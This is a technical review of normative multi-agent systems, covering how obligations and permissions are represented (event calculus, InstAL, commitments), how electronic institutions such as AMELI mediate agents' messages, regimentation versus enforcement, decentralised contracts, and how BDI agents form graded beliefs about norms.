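A fluent F has value V at time t₂ if an act E gave it that value at an earlier time t₁ and no act between t₁ and t₂ ended that value. Obligations, permissions, powers and sanctions are all fluents.

In the example, a mapping agency auctions a survey job to explorers. At time 8 the agency awards the job to explorer e2. A time-out at 9 obliges e2 to report its result, and a second time-out at 10 ends the obligation. Under a further axiom, the second time-out also initiates a sanction if the obligation still holds at that moment. It does, because by convention a fluent starts to hold only after the moment an act initiates it, and still holds at the moment an act terminates it. So e2 has the obligation at time 10 only, and at time 11 the record shows a sanction instead.

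From the full list of events, the software can work out every agent's normative position now or at any past moment. Artikis and colleagues also wrote the same protocol in another language, C+, whose solver can search for sequences of events that lead to a given outcome. They used it to check whether an agent could ever have the power to do something without permission to do it. With three explorers and two rounds of bidding, the protocol runs for at most 22 steps, and the solver found no such case within that limit. The C+ solver was too slow for a running system, but the event calculus program was fast enough.

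Hashmi and colleagues identify two difficulties with using the standard event calculus for obligations. First, a fluent starts to hold at the instant after the event, but some duties begin at once (taking off one's shoes on entering a mosque) and others begin after a delay. Second, initiating a fluent that already holds changes nothing. If a buyer buys two crates of fish from the same seller at the same price, and the obligation fluent does not identify the purchase, the record will contain one debt instead of two. To fix the first difficulty, they add a separate predicate for obligations, with an explicit delay between the triggering event and the start of the duty.

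### Checking every possible history

A designer often wants to know what could happen under a set of norms before any agent arrives. Cliffe, De Vos and Padget (2007), in *Answer set programming for representing and reasoning about virtual institutions*, argue that institutions will be really useful only if designers can prove that a property holds, or does not hold, in all possible encounters. Their language, InstAL, translates norms into an answer set program, which is a type of logic program. A solver then finds every complete set of conclusions that the program's rules support, and each set describes one possible history of the institution.

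In an InstAL specification, observed events generate institutional events, following the idea of counts-as, and the institutional events start or end fluents such as powers and permissions. *Normative Run-Time Reasoning for Institutionally-Situated BDI Agents* (Balke, De Vos and colleagues, 2011) applies InstAL to mobile phones that save battery by sharing a download. Alice's phone fetches chunks 1 and 3 of a file, Bob's fetches chunks 2 and 4, and the phones then exchange chunks directly. After receiving a chunk, a phone has no permission to receive another until it has sent one. It still has the power to receive, so another chunk can arrive, but the institution then records a violation and withdraws the power.

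The solver's histories showed that the whole group benefits if the phones comply. They also showed that a phone loses nothing by a breach at the very end, because the penalty has nothing left to affect. With only four chunks, Alice's first breach is of this kind, since the second chunk from Bob completes her file. More oddly, Bob can put Alice in violation by sending her two chunks in a row while she does nothing, because a phone in this model automatically receives any chunk the other sends.

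When Balke and colleagues implement the design, they drop the penalty because the institution would have to rely on phones to penalise themselves. The institution records the violation instead, and other agents can take it into account later. Hopton, Cliffe and colleagues (2010) acknowledge in *InstQL* that InstAL helps designers express permission, power and violation but does not help them query the result, so they provide a separate query language.

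### Norms as sources of commitments

Viganò, Fornara and Colombetti (2005), in *An Operational Approach to Norms in Artificial Institutions*, treat norms as rules that create commitments between agents. A commitment has the form

Comm(state, debtor, creditor, content)

A proposed commitment is "unset" until the debtor responds. It becomes "pending" if the debtor accepts it and "cancelled" if the debtor refuses it. The commitment's content is a statement about a period of time. A pending commitment becomes "fulfilled" when that statement turns out true and "violated" when it turns out false.

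In the Dutch auction example, declaring a winner triggers a norm that creates a pending commitment. Its content is that the winner pays the price to the agent handling the transaction at least once between then and the deadline. The creditor is an agent that represents the institution. Only the creditor can cancel a pending commitment, so the seller cannot release the winner from it.

Each application of a norm creates a new commitment, which solves the problem of the two crates and lets the institution count violations. A market that excludes buyers after their third late payment can read the number of late payments from its record. A single sanctioned/not sanctioned fluent would not contain that number.

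### Acts that no norm mentions

If the buyer asks the seller for a receipt in the payment scene and no norm mentions receipts, the four approaches treat the request differently.

| Approach | Status of the request |
|---|---|
| García-Camino and colleagues' sample rules | Not accepted, but not punished |
| Artikis and colleagues' event calculus example | Forbidden and without effect, but not sanctioned |
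| InstAL | A violation, if the institution observes such requests |
| Viganò and colleagues' commitments | Permitted |

The first three work from lists of permissions. In the phone example, even the ticks of the clock have an explicit permission. Viganò and colleagues treat an act as permitted if there is no commitment either to do it or to refrain from it. García-Camino and colleagues object to this type of default because they consider it safer to permit a known set of acts and forbid the rest.

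Their objection is only partly convincing, because Viganò and colleagues also require authorisation for acts that change institutional facts. An unauthorised agent can announce a new price, but the price stays the same. The objection still applies to harmful acts that change no institutional fact. For instance, an auctioneer needs no authorisation to tell a friend the seller's secret reserve price, so this would be permitted unless the designer had thought to forbid it.

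A participant also has to know the default. An agent whose norm model contained every listed norm word for word would still get its normative position wrong if it assumed the wrong default.

### Does the record show the deadline?

García-Camino and colleagues criticise the event calculus approach because an agent cannot tell from an obligation fluent alone when its duty is due. They argue that the agent also needs to see the part of the theory that describes what happens when the deadline is missed.

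This is true of the survey example, where the record at time 10 contains e2's obligation to report its result but no time. The deadline appears only in the axioms about the second time-out. Artikis and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they note that they specify such intervals implicitly, through the conditions that start and end them. But the weakness comes from how they wrote the obligation, since the event calculus allows a designer to add a date to the fluent itself.

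García-Camino and colleagues' language can attach a deadline to an obligation as a constraint, but their own example also lacks one. The only time constraint in the printed car record is 13 < T1, so a buyer that read it would learn the earliest time it could pay, but not the latest. Of the examples here, only the Dutch auction commitment includes the deadline in the obligation itself.

When a deadline depends on an event, such as the arrival of a delivery, its date may be unknown in advance. Even when the record gives a date, as in T1 ≤ 20, it does not show whether the debt still holds after time 20 or how large the fine is, so an agent deciding whether to pay late needs the rules as well as the state.

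### Where the record goes wrong

An institution that applies its rules correctly can still have a false record if it misses an event. García-Camino and colleagues treat anything absent from the state as false, and justify this by assuming that the software has access to every interaction it regulates. That assumption fails if the buyer hands over 1200 in cash at time 17. The record contains no payment, so at time 21 the institution registers a violation even though the buyer has paid in full. Artikis and colleagues face the opposite error, recording work that was never done, because in their example an explorer discharges its duty by reporting a result. They say a realistic version should also require observable evidence that the explorer did the work.

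A dated history makes such mistakes easier to correct. If the seller later confirms the cash payment, an event calculus program can add it at time 17 and recalculate everything after it. A system that keeps only the latest state needs special rules to cancel the violation, refund the fine and undo whatever else followed.

Other errors come from combinations of rules that each look reasonable. The 10 per cent fine applies to whatever credit remains, so a buyer that starts with 3000 and keeps asking to leave has 2700, then 2430, and so on. After the ninth request it has about 1162 and can no longer afford the car. But if it makes its first two requests in the same round, both fines reduce the original 3000 to 2700, so the second request is free.

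Even the formal definition of an update can lead a small set of rules to produce a contradictory record. García-Camino and colleagues define the effect of several updates by applying each one separately to the old state and taking the union of the results. Read literally, this keeps every fact that a rule removes, because the other updates leave it in place. After the fine, the buyer's credit would be recorded as both 3000 and 2700. García-Camino and colleagues clearly intend removals to be final, and a programmer would soon notice the problem.

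Aştefănoaei and colleagues found a related problem when they tried to guarantee that every violation leads to its sanction. Their system first works out the violations and then adds the sanctions. A sanction can change the facts so that a further counts-as rule applies. For instance, a fine might leave a passenger in debt, and being in debt might itself be a violation. The system has already finished looking for violations, so the new one goes unrecorded at least until somebody acts again.

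Designers can look for such interactions in advance, but checking for logical contradictions will not find them all. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of one rule that forbids crossing a red light and another that forbids it but lets the driver make amends by paying a fine. The two rules are logically consistent, but it is unclear whether a driver who pays has done anything wrong. The paper describes several tools for finding conflicts between norms and reports that developers had tried them only on small but fairly realistic cases.

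## How institutional agents mediate a dialogue

Electronic institutions use their own programs to keep the institutional state, because each participant would gain from small errors in its own favour. An institutional agent updates the state, and a governor carries every message to and from one participant. How these programs divide the work affects which rules a participant can break without consequence and how much it can find out about its own position.

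### Keeping the shared record

García-Camino and colleagues use a single institutional agent and one governor for each participant. A governor gets its code from the institution's specification, so the designers can guarantee that it follows the protocol, but it makes no decisions of its own. The external agents, which can be software or people, choose which message to send when the protocol allows two, and what price to fill in when it leaves one blank.

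The record is a set of entries in a tuple space, a shared blackboard where programs can post, read and delete entries without waiting for one another. Governors exchange messages by posting them there. An external agent has only a private channel to its own governor, so it cannot post to the blackboard directly. Each fact in the institutional state is a separate entry. If the whole state were one entry, the governors would have to take turns changing it.

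The institutional agent still needs moments when nobody is writing. A flag on the blackboard carries the number of the current state, and governors may write only while the flag is up. A governor also posts a notice before it starts and takes it down when it has finished. The institutional agent repeats the following cycle:

1. Wait for T milliseconds, where T is a setting of the institution.
2. Check that no governor has a notice up.
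3. Take down the flag, which closes the record.
4. Read the facts of the current state, number N, and the update rules.
5. Apply the rules and post the resulting facts as state N + 1.
6. Put up a flag with the new number, which reopens the record.

The choice of T can change who wins an auction. All messages that governors post between two closings go into the same update. The paper's sample clock advances once per update, so these messages have the same time stamp. If T were 500 in an auction with the Blanes collision rule, two buyers who pressed 300 milliseconds apart could easily appear to have collided, and neither would get the lot. A smaller T would make this rarer but would shut the governors out more often.

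The printed program can also cause long waits. A governor puts up its notice before it consults its external agent and takes it down only after the agent has chosen, so one participant that takes a minute to choose delays the next update for everyone. With many participants, the institutional agent may hardly ever find the record free. If each of 20 governors independently has its notice up half the time, all the notices are down at about one check in a million. A designer could fix this by taking down the flag before checking, so that no new notices appear, and could use time-outs to limit the delay from a slow participant.

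### How a governor narrows the choice

A governor knows its agent's role and the current point in the scene, and it reads the institutional state from the blackboard. It first lists the messages that the protocol lets the agent send or receive at this point, then deletes any that the institutional state prohibits. If any of the remaining messages are obligatory, it keeps only those. The external agent then picks from what is left and fills in the blanks.

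Suppose a payment scene lets a buyer pay, query the bill or ask to leave. The buyer owes money and is prohibited from leaving. The governor deletes the request to leave because of the prohibition, and then deletes the query because paying is obligatory. The buyer can then either pay or stay silent.

García-Camino and colleagues call this version "draconian" because an external agent can never even attempt a prohibited message. This governor also makes their rules for fining prohibited attempts pointless, since no such attempts occur. A looser governor would post the buyer's request to leave as an attempt, and the update rules could then fine the buyer, block the request or do both.

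The treatment of obligations seems just as "draconian". A buyer that suspects a mistake in the bill must pay before it can query the bill, although no norm forbids the question. A designer could fix this by having the governor list the obligatory messages first and leave the others available.

To help it choose, an external agent can ask its governor for its current obligations. The sample query searches the blackboard for that agent's obligations but does not fetch the numerical constraints, which are separate entries. If the query is taken literally, the car buyer in the previous section would learn that it must pay some price at some time, but not the figure of 1200. The buyer could recover the figure from the offer it accepted, but an agent that copied the answer directly into its norm model would record a debt without the amount.

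### The path of a message in AMELI

AMELI, the software that runs the Barcelona group's specifications, splits the institutional agent's work among several programs.

| Program | How many | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Institution manager | One per running institution | Admits agents and starts new scenes |
| Transition manager | One per transition | Routes agents from one scene to the next |
| Scene manager | One per running scene | Checks messages and keeps the state of the scene |
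| Governor | One per participant | Carries messages and tracks obligations |

Participants can communicate directly only with their governors. An agent needs only the ability to open a communication channel to take part, so its programmer can use any language or design. Each scene has its own manager, so a slow negotiation in one trade room need not delay a negotiation in another, as it could if all scenes shared a single record.

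Suppose a buyer in a trade room wants to submit a demand for 10 units at 18 euros. It sends its governor a message that identifies the conversation, the action and the details. The governor replies "agree" if the message has the correct form, "refuse" if it doesn't, and "unknown" if it cannot interpret the message. In this case it agrees and forwards the demand to the scene manager, which compares it with the edges leading out of the current state and tests any constraints on them. The demand passes, so the scene manager updates the scene and sends the demand to the trade manager's governor, which delivers it. The buyer's governor then reports success. The process takes seven messages, including replies, instead of the one needed if the two agents communicated directly.

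BIGWire's rejected bid for 0 units took the same path but stopped at the scene manager, so the scene's state did not change and the trade manager never received the bid. Failure messages like the one BIGWire got include a reason, although Esteva and colleagues do not say how detailed it is. If the bid had the correct form, BIGWire would have received an "agree" before the failure message. An agent that took the "agree" to mean acceptance would have a bid in its norm model that did not exist in the market.

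Governors also keep track of what their agents owe. For each norm in the specification, the governor has an activation rule, which it uses to create a fulfilment rule when the norm applies. In simplified form:

accepted(offer, price) → add obligation(pay, price), add fulfilment rule for this price

paid(price) → remove obligation(pay, price), remove this rule

If a buyer accepts an offer of 10 units at 18 euros, the activation rule adds an obligation to pay 180 euros. The governor copies that amount into the fulfilment rule, so a payment of 90 euros for something else does not fulfil the obligation. Once the buyer pays 180 euros, the governor removes both the obligation and the fulfilment rule.

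This arrangement has two limits. The governor's rules use only the messages that its own agent has sent or received, so the governor would miss an obligation that arose from a conversation between two other agents. García-Camino and colleagues can handle such a norm because their institutional agent sees the whole record. The governor also has no rule for a buyer that never pays, so the obligation stays on its list.

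An agent in AMELI can put five questions to its governor:

- What obligations do I have outstanding?
- What state is this scene in?
- Who else is in the scene?
- Which transitions can I reach from this scene?
- Which scenes can I join from this transition?

A buyer in the trade room can ask about the state of the scene to find out whether it is still free to leave. Governors also send some information unprompted, including time-outs, arrivals and departures, and obligations that their agents have acquired or fulfilled. But an agent cannot ask which messages it may send now. It has to work that out from the scene graph, so it still needs much of the specification in its norm model.

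### Regimentation or enforcement

Dastani, Grossi and colleagues object in *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* that agents can never violate norms in AMELI. This is true of messages that break the protocol. It fits obligations less well, because a buyer can fail to pay. However, the pair of rules above gives the institution no way to record that failure as a violation.

They compare regimentation to ticket gates at a station. Gates keep out everyone without a ticket, at a considerable cost to the autonomy of travellers, and checking people one by one can cause queues. Fines leave travellers free to break the rule, but only work if the railway can detect who has no ticket. Dastani and colleagues designed a programming language that supports both. In it, a version of the railway example from the previous section takes three rules:

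{at platform, no ticket} ⇒ {viol₁}

{in train, no ticket} ⇒ {viol⊥}

{viol₁} ⇒ {fined 10}

The software blocks any action that would lead to the reserved marker viol⊥, whereas an ordinary marker such as viol₁ only triggers a sanction. A designer can therefore switch a single norm from enforcement to regimentation by changing one symbol, without choosing one method for the whole institution.

The best argument for enforcement is that some violations are useful. Singh and Chopra, in *Computational Governance and Violable Contracts for Blockchain Applications*, describe a hospital that forbids nurses to share a patient's data without consent. Bob, a nurse, sends Charlie's data to a cardiologist because Charlie has a medical emergency and is unable to consent. If a governor had blocked the message, Charlie could have died. If the message goes through, the hospital has a record of the violation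 and can still decide to reward Bob for it.

Adding an exception for emergencies to the rule would deal with Charlie's case, but somebody has to foresee every such exception. If any nurse can unlock the data by declaring an emergency, the hospital has to check afterwards whether the emergency was real, which is very close to enforcement.

Some violations, however, cannot be repaired. If Bob sold the data to a newspaper, no fine would make it private again. Regimentation also blocks honest mistakes, such as a bid for 0 units, before they do harm. It therefore makes most sense when the damage would be permanent and legitimate exceptions are rare. A credit limit in a fish auction meets both conditions fairly well, since the fish may spoil before the market can resell it. Breaches of medical confidentiality also do permanent damage, but legitimate exceptions to it are not rare.

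Often the institution has no choice, because it can't intercept the act. Singh and Chopra also consider a holiday apartment where guests may not smoke or leave the windows open during the day. No software can stop a guest from opening a window. The rental agency can install sensors, but a smoke detector may go off because of a deep fryer, so guests need a way to contest the readings. AMELI can block violations of its protocol only because every act it regulates is a message that passes through a governor.

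Blocking also requires rules that are explicit enough for a program to apply. In *Fencing the Open Fields*, Noriega compares two real systems that differ in how explicit their rules are. MASFIT lets remote buyers use software agents to bid in several Catalan fish auctions at once. Its rules are explicit and its governors apply them strictly, so a buyer agent can choose only the details of the messages it may send. Noriega considers this freedom enough for an auction.

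His other system is Compranet, through which Mexican federal agencies buy goods and services. It enforces deadlines and basic procedure, but the law behind it leaves room for interpretation. Compranet therefore relies on published information, the opposed interests of buyers and suppliers, heavy penalties, and a central authority that settles disagreements. A governor could reject a late bid, but it could hardly decide whether an agency had awarded a contract fairly.

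### An institution that only advises

An institution can also inform agents of their obligations and permissions without blocking what they do. *Governing Intelligent Virtual Agent Behaviour with Norms* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2013) proposes this to make characters in the virtual world Second Life behave more believably. A BDI agent controls each character. The character's perceptions go both to this agent and to an institution written in InstAL, the norm language described earlier. The institution works out the resulting obligations and permissions and informs the agents, which can also query it.

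In one example, several characters are waiting in a queue when an old or disabled person arrives. The institution sends those waiting an obligation to make space at the front. Obligations have the form

obl(act, deadline, violation)

so the agent learns the deadline along with the duty, which most of the records in the previous section would not have shown it. The agent performs the act if it fits its own beliefs and goals. Otherwise it ignores the obligation and may face a sanction.

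Lee and colleagues point out that an agent that automatically adopted every obligation as a goal would in effect be under regimentation, even though the institution blocks nothing. An outside observer who saw only perfect compliance could not tell whether the institution or the agent's design was responsible.

This approach still depends on what the characters observe, because the institution observes the world through them. If none of them notices that the new arrival is old or disabled, nobody receives an obligation. The paper is a short outline of the framework and reports no test of whether people find the characters more believable.

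### Load, delay and trust

Passing every message through a mediator takes time, but nobody seems to have published measurements of how much it takes in these designs. Esteva and colleagues argue that AMELI can scale because its programs can run on several machines, but they don't measure load or delay. García-Camino and colleagues don't measure either for their blackboard. The closest evidence is the slowdown of the early OCeAN auction, which had a different design.

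The lack of figures matters because the Barcelona group regards load as a weakness. In *Infrastructures to engineer open environments as electronic institutions*, a survey of their software, de Jonge, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues concede that a central installation of AMELI may fail under network traffic as the number of users increases, but they don't say at what number. They add that somebody has to provide the server and that participants have to rely on a third party.

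In MASFIT, the company that supplies the auction technology co-owns the virtual market and also offers buyers ready-made bidding agents. Noriega notes that this blurs the distinction between an independent market and one of its customers. A buyer's governor belongs to the market and carries all of the buyer's bids, so a dishonest operator could decide who wins a falling-price auction by delaying one stop signal by half a second.

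De Jonge and colleagues respond to the problems of a central server with a peer-to-peer version of AMELI that runs on users' computers. When the institution needs a new governor or scene manager, the network picks a computer to host it, at random in the version they describe. External agents stay outside the network and connect directly to their governors, because messages inside it may pass through several computers, where an agent could alter them. The scene manager for an auction may therefore run on a bidder's computer, and it is far from obvious that participants should trust that bidder more than a company with a reputation to lose.

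### Doing without a mediator

Singh and Chopra want to remove the mediator. Chopra's *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* reviews two decades of work on systems in which no single program computes the norms. Each party keeps a database of the messages it has sent and received, and uses it to work out who owes what. At a minimum, both the party with an obligation and the party that can demand its fulfilment must do this.

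In his main example, a seller's quote creates a conditional commitment. If the buyer accepts and pays at least the quoted price within five days, the seller has ten days to deliver. If the seller misses that deadline, a second commitment requires a refund within two days. A language called Cupid translates such commitments into database queries, so that each party can check the status of a commitment. Five lines of Cupid can produce a thousand lines of query code.

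The messages follow an "information protocol", which specifies what a party must know before it can send each message. For instance, the seller needs an address before it can deliver. Once both parties know that the buyer has accepted, payment and delivery can happen in either order or at the same time, because neither depends on information from the other. The messages can therefore travel over a network that loses some and delivers others out of order. Singh (2025), in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, also requires that all choices be local and that correctness not depend on later interactions.

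With no program between the parties, nothing can block a message. Chopra considers regimentation generally impossible in this setting, and also undesirable, because an agent exercises its autonomy as much in breaking a commitment as in keeping it. The parties respond to violations through further norms, such as the duty to refund.

The difficulty is keeping the databases consistent. Suppose the network loses the buyer's payment message. The buyer's database shows that the seller must deliver within ten days, while the seller's shows no such duty. On day eleven, the buyer concludes that the seller has broken its commitment, and the seller believes it has done nothing wrong. Chopra reports an algorithm that each party can run locally to keep their conclusions compatible. That should handle lost messages between honest parties, but it's hard to see how it could handle a seller that has the payment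 and denies it.

A blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, can give both parties the same history. In Singh and Chopra's design, a program reads this history and reports whether a contract is satisfied, violated or expired, but does not act on the result. They contrast this with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out agreements automatically. One smart contract, a venture fund called the DAO, lost about $50 million when an attacker exploited a flaw in it. Users recovered only by agreeing to abandon part of the ledger, including legitimate transactions. Removing the operator therefore does not make regimentation safe, because the software applies faulty rules as strictly as good ones.

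The ledger also brings back some of the central control that the decentralised design was meant to avoid. Its integrity depends on whoever controls most of the computing power, and a program still filters the events that go into it. Each norm belongs to an organisation with the authority to settle disputes, so participants still have to trust that organisation, although they do not have to trust one company with every message.

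A falling-price auction is a particularly hard case for the decentralised approach. The first buyer to stop the clock wins, so the buyers must agree on the order of messages, which two buyers cannot establish from their separate databases. An auctioneer could receive the signals and announce the winner, but the buyers would then have to trust the auctioneer much as they would otherwise trust the mediator. The decentralised approach is more convincing for contracts between two firms that both keep good records, where a delay of a few seconds rarely matters.

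Central control can also help an institution gain acceptance. Compranet was a single procurement system, although its designers could have given every government agency its own. Noriega admits that this concentrated the risk of technical and political failure, but argues that it made the rules easier to introduce and signalled a clear authority in a market prone to corruption.

Participants can protect themselves against a bad mediator by contract. In MASFIT, the technology company commits to a level of service, with penalties if the system malfunctions, and an insurance policy may cover the cost. Such contracts work better against breakdowns than against favouritism, because a losing buyer would probably notice if the auction stopped for an hour but has little chance of noticing that its signal arrived half a second late.

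## What an agent believes about the state of the norms

A buyer that could read the market's whole record would still need a norm model of its own, because the record covers only what has already happened. Before raising its arm in an auction, a buyer has to know that the gesture would count as a bid. Criado, Argente and colleagues use this example in *Reasoning About Constitutive Norms in BDI Agents* to argue that agents need constitutive norms when they choose what to do.

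Most agents cannot read the whole record. In AMELI, a participant can ask its governor five questions, but none are about what other participants owe, so a buyer has to work out for itself whether a seller is late. *Social Power and Norms* (Lopez y Lopez, 2003) describes open societies as systems whose members have imperfect knowledge and whose norms change frequently. The record can also be wrong, as it was about the cash payment that the institution did not detect. A buyer that kept no account of its own would have no grounds for contesting the penalty.

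### Four beliefs about one norm

Take the rule that a buyer who wins a lot must pay for it. An agent acting on this rule needs at least four beliefs, which researchers call normative beliefs:

- The market has such a rule.
- The rule applies to this agent, because it entered the market as a buyer.
- The rule is in force for it now, because it has just won a lot.
- It has paid, or it has not.

An agent can be wrong about any of these while being right about the ones before it. For example, an agent that missed the announcement that it had won knows the rule and its own role but doesn't know that it has a debt.

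An agent needs grounds for the first belief, that a norm exists, because not every demand is a norm. Criado Pacheco, in *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, reports the view of Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum that an agent should test a candidate norm before accepting that it exists. The agent should reject the candidate if the issuer is not a recognised authority, as when a rival tells a buyer to stop bidding. It should also reject the candidate if the people addressed are outside the authority's scope, as when an auctioneer orders people in the street outside to keep quiet.

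Conte and Castelfranchi distinguished two ways of putting norms into an agent. A designer can build them in as constraints, or the agent can represent them as mental objects, separate from its goals and other beliefs. Criado Pacheco later preferred the second because such an agent can join institutions its designer did not foresee, and isn't limited to its old rules when circumstances change.

*A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems* (López y López, Luck and d'Inverno) presents a formal model of such an agent. The model gives a norm seven parts: the goals it sets, the agents it addresses, the agents who benefit, the context in which it applies, the exceptions, the rewards and the punishments. The agent adopts a norm if it recognises itself as an addressee, has not already adopted the norm, knows that a recognised authority issued it, and has reasons to stay in the society.

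The printed formula for the authority condition is weaker than the prose description. It requires that there is some person who issued the norm if and only if that person is an authority, and someone who neither issued the norm nor is an authority meets that requirement. Read literally, the formula would let an agent adopt a norm based only on a rumour.

An adopted norm becomes active when its context holds and no exception applies according to the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong or incomplete. The buyer that missed the announcement has no active duty to pay in its own model, although the market's record shows the debt.

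López y López and colleagues define fulfilment for one addressee at a time, since some addressees of a norm may comply while others do not. Each agent that adopts a norm therefore works with its own copy, called a norm instance. Beliefs about other agents' instances matter too, because the fulfilment or violation of one norm can be the context of another. In their example, an employer owes a salary once the employees have done their work, so an employer that is wrong about whether the work was done will also be wrong about whether it owes the salary.

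The paper is inconsistent about how much agents know. In one passage, all agents in the society know the norms, but the formal definition of a normative multi-agent system requires only that each member has adopted at least one of the general norms. The weaker assumption is more realistic, and it allows an agent to be ignorant of a rule.

### Constitutive norms inside the agent

In the model of López y López and colleagues, a belief has no degree of certainty. Criado and colleagues let the agent be more or less sure of a belief, and use constitutive norms to connect its beliefs about the physical world with its beliefs about the institution. They write a constitutive norm as a triple

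⟨BF, IF, C⟩

where BF is a brute fact, IF is an institutional fact and C is the context. In context C, BF counts as IF. The agent itself is a tuple ⟨B, D, I, N⟩ of beliefs, desires, intentions and norms. A belief has the form belief(γ, ρ), where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how certain the agent is of γ. For a desire, the number measures how much the agent wants γ. The norms in N have no number, so the agent can doubt whether a hand went up but not whether a raised hand is a bid.

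The main rule takes the agent from physical to institutional beliefs:

belief(BF, ρ₁) and belief(C, ρ₂) → belief(IF, ρ₁ × ρ₂)

Under a second rule, an agent that believes to degree ρ₁ that the brute fact is false infers to degree ρ₁ × ρ₂ that the institutional fact is false. When the agent has no evidence either way, it treats the matter as uncertain, whereas García-Camino and colleagues' institution treats anything missing from its record as false.

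The second rule is safe only if there is just one way to bring about the institutional fact. A driver who keeps to the speed limit but goes through a red light could infer from the speed norm that it has committed no offence.

### The driving-offence norm

The example that Criado and colleagues use is a Spanish traffic rule, under which driving at more than 50 km/h in a town counts as a driving offence:

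⟨speed(V), drivingOffence(V), inTown(T, V) ∧ speed(V) > 50⟩

Suppose an agent is 0.8 certain that its car is inside the town boundary and 0.9 certain that the car is going faster than 50. In the printed norm, the speed limit is part of the context, and the brute fact is only that the car has a speed, which the agent can believe to degree 1. The article gives no rule for combining two conditions within a context, but Criado Pacheco's thesis takes the lower of the two degrees, which here is 0.8. The agent then believes to degree 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 that the car is committing an offence.

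In the thesis's wording of the norm, exceeding 50 is the brute fact and being in town is the context. With this wording and the same evidence, the article's rule gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The multiplication assumes that the two conditions are independent. If both readings come from the same satellite receiver, they may be wrong at the same time. If we treat the degrees as probabilities, the chance that both conditions hold could then be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8, so the assumption introduces little error here. With two degrees of 0.5, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

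The wording matters more for a driver who obeys the law. If someone drives at 40 km/h in town, the agent can infer from the thesis's version that there is no offence, but it can infer nothing from the article's version because the context does not hold.

### From institutional desires to physical ones

An agent cannot change the institutional state directly. It cannot simply become married, but it can sign a contract that counts as marriage. Criado and colleagues therefore add a rule that runs the other way:

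desire(IF, ρ₁) and belief(C, ρ₂) → desire(BF, ρ₁ × ρ₂)

A matching rule turns a desire to avoid the institutional fact into a desire to avoid the brute fact. A driver who has a desire of degree 1 to avoid offences, and is 0.8 certain of being in town, acquires a desire of degree 0.8 not to drive faster than 50. The agent thus takes account of acts it has not yet performed by reasoning back from an outcome it wants or fears.

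This again depends on the thesis's wording. In the article's wording, the context holds only once the car is speeding, and the new desire, read literally, is for the car to have no speed.

In a longer example, agent a wants to marry agent b and to get a mortgage with b. Under one norm, a formalised contract between a couple counts as marriage. Under another, a formalised deed between married agents counts as a mortgage (the paper acknowledges that real mortgages do not require marriage). The agent formalises the marriage contract, infers that it is married, and only then desires to formalise the deed.

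The agent cannot acquire that desire earlier because the rule requires it to believe that the context holds. If it had wanted only the mortgage, these rules would never have led it to marry first. So the model lets an agent look ahead, but only one step at a time.

Certainty also falls along such a chain. The agent might be 0.9 certain of each of three things: that it and b are a couple, that they formalised the marriage contract, and that they formalised the deed. It then believes in the marriage to degree 0.81 and in the mortgage to degree 0.73.

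An agent may also learn an institutional fact directly, for instance from a program that announces executed contracts, and the announcement may differ from what the agent has inferred. An "observation-realistic" agent keeps the belief it already has, while a "norm-realistic" agent replaces it with the inferred one. Taken literally, the first policy also makes the agent keep old inferences, since these are among its existing beliefs. To limit the policy to observations, a programmer would need to record where each belief came from.

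### Does the reasoning help?

To test these rules, Criado and colleagues simulated an institution with 10 institutional facts and a physical world with 20 facts that could be true or false. They generated 10 constitutive norms at random, one for each institutional fact. Three agents observed the world with random errors, updated their beliefs and acted at random for 400 steps. One agent ignored constitutive norms, one was norm-realistic and one was observation-realistic. At each step, an agent had a 0.25 probability of being able to observe a given institutional fact directly. They ran the simulation 1,000 times.

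The agents' judgements of which institutional facts were true received a score called the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of facts the agent correctly judged true and false, and FP and FN are the numbers it wrongly judged true and false. A score of 1 means perfect tracking, and 0 means tracking no better than chance.

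| Agent | MCC | Effect of making more institutional facts visible |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores constitutive norms | 0.23 | Rises most steeply |
| Norm-realistic | 0.49 | None |
| Observation-realistic | 0.59 | Rises |

When every institutional fact was visible, the agent that ignored norms did as well as the observation-realistic agent, and both did better than the norm-realistic one. This is probably because a direct observation involves one noisy reading, while an inference usually combines two. More noise reduced all three scores by similar amounts, so reasoning from observations did not make agents more vulnerable to errors in them.

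These conditions favoured the method. Every agent knew all the norms from a public repository and interpreted them the same way. The norms never changed, and the simulated institution always applied them correctly. Since each institutional fact had only one norm, the rule for negative evidence could not produce the red-light mistake. The results therefore show that inference helps an agent that observes the institution poorly, but they do not show how well inference works when the agent's set of norms is mistaken.

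The agent that ignored norms was also a weak comparison for testing degrees of belief, since it made no inferences. Criado Pacheco's thesis makes a better comparison, between agents with graded beliefs and agents that reasoned about constitutive norms but treated every belief as either true or false. The agents with graded beliefs scored 0.53 and the others 0.41. However, the others also discarded any norm whose importance fell below a cut-off, which may explain part of the difference.

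### Recognised norms and active norms

The thesis also describes n-BDI, an architecture that extends a BDI agent with two stores. The norm acquisition context contains every norm that the agent has recognised as applicable in its environment. The norm compliance context contains instances, which are norms that the agent believes are now active for a particular agent.

The running example is an assistant that plans driving routes. It has recognised a norm that car drivers must slow down in areas with heavy rain, and this norm stays in the first store whatever the weather. Suppose a weather service reports a 75 per cent chance of heavy rain in area a1, and the assistant is 0.5 certain that its user is driving a car. It then creates an instance in the second store, whose degree comes from the formula

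f(a, b) = ab / (1 − a − b + 2ab)

With these values, the result is 0.75. If the assistant later believes to degree 0.6 that the rain has stopped, it subtracts 0.6 and the instance falls to 0.15. An instance that reaches 0 disappears.

The separation lets the assistant forget a duty without forgetting the rule. It also shows which belief needs correcting. If the user complains about having to drive slowly in sunshine, the assistant needs a better weather report, but if the rule does not exist in that country, it needs a better source on traffic law. The expiry rule does not distinguish a duty that the driver fulfilled from one that merely lapsed, so the agent would have to keep the fourth kind of belief elsewhere.

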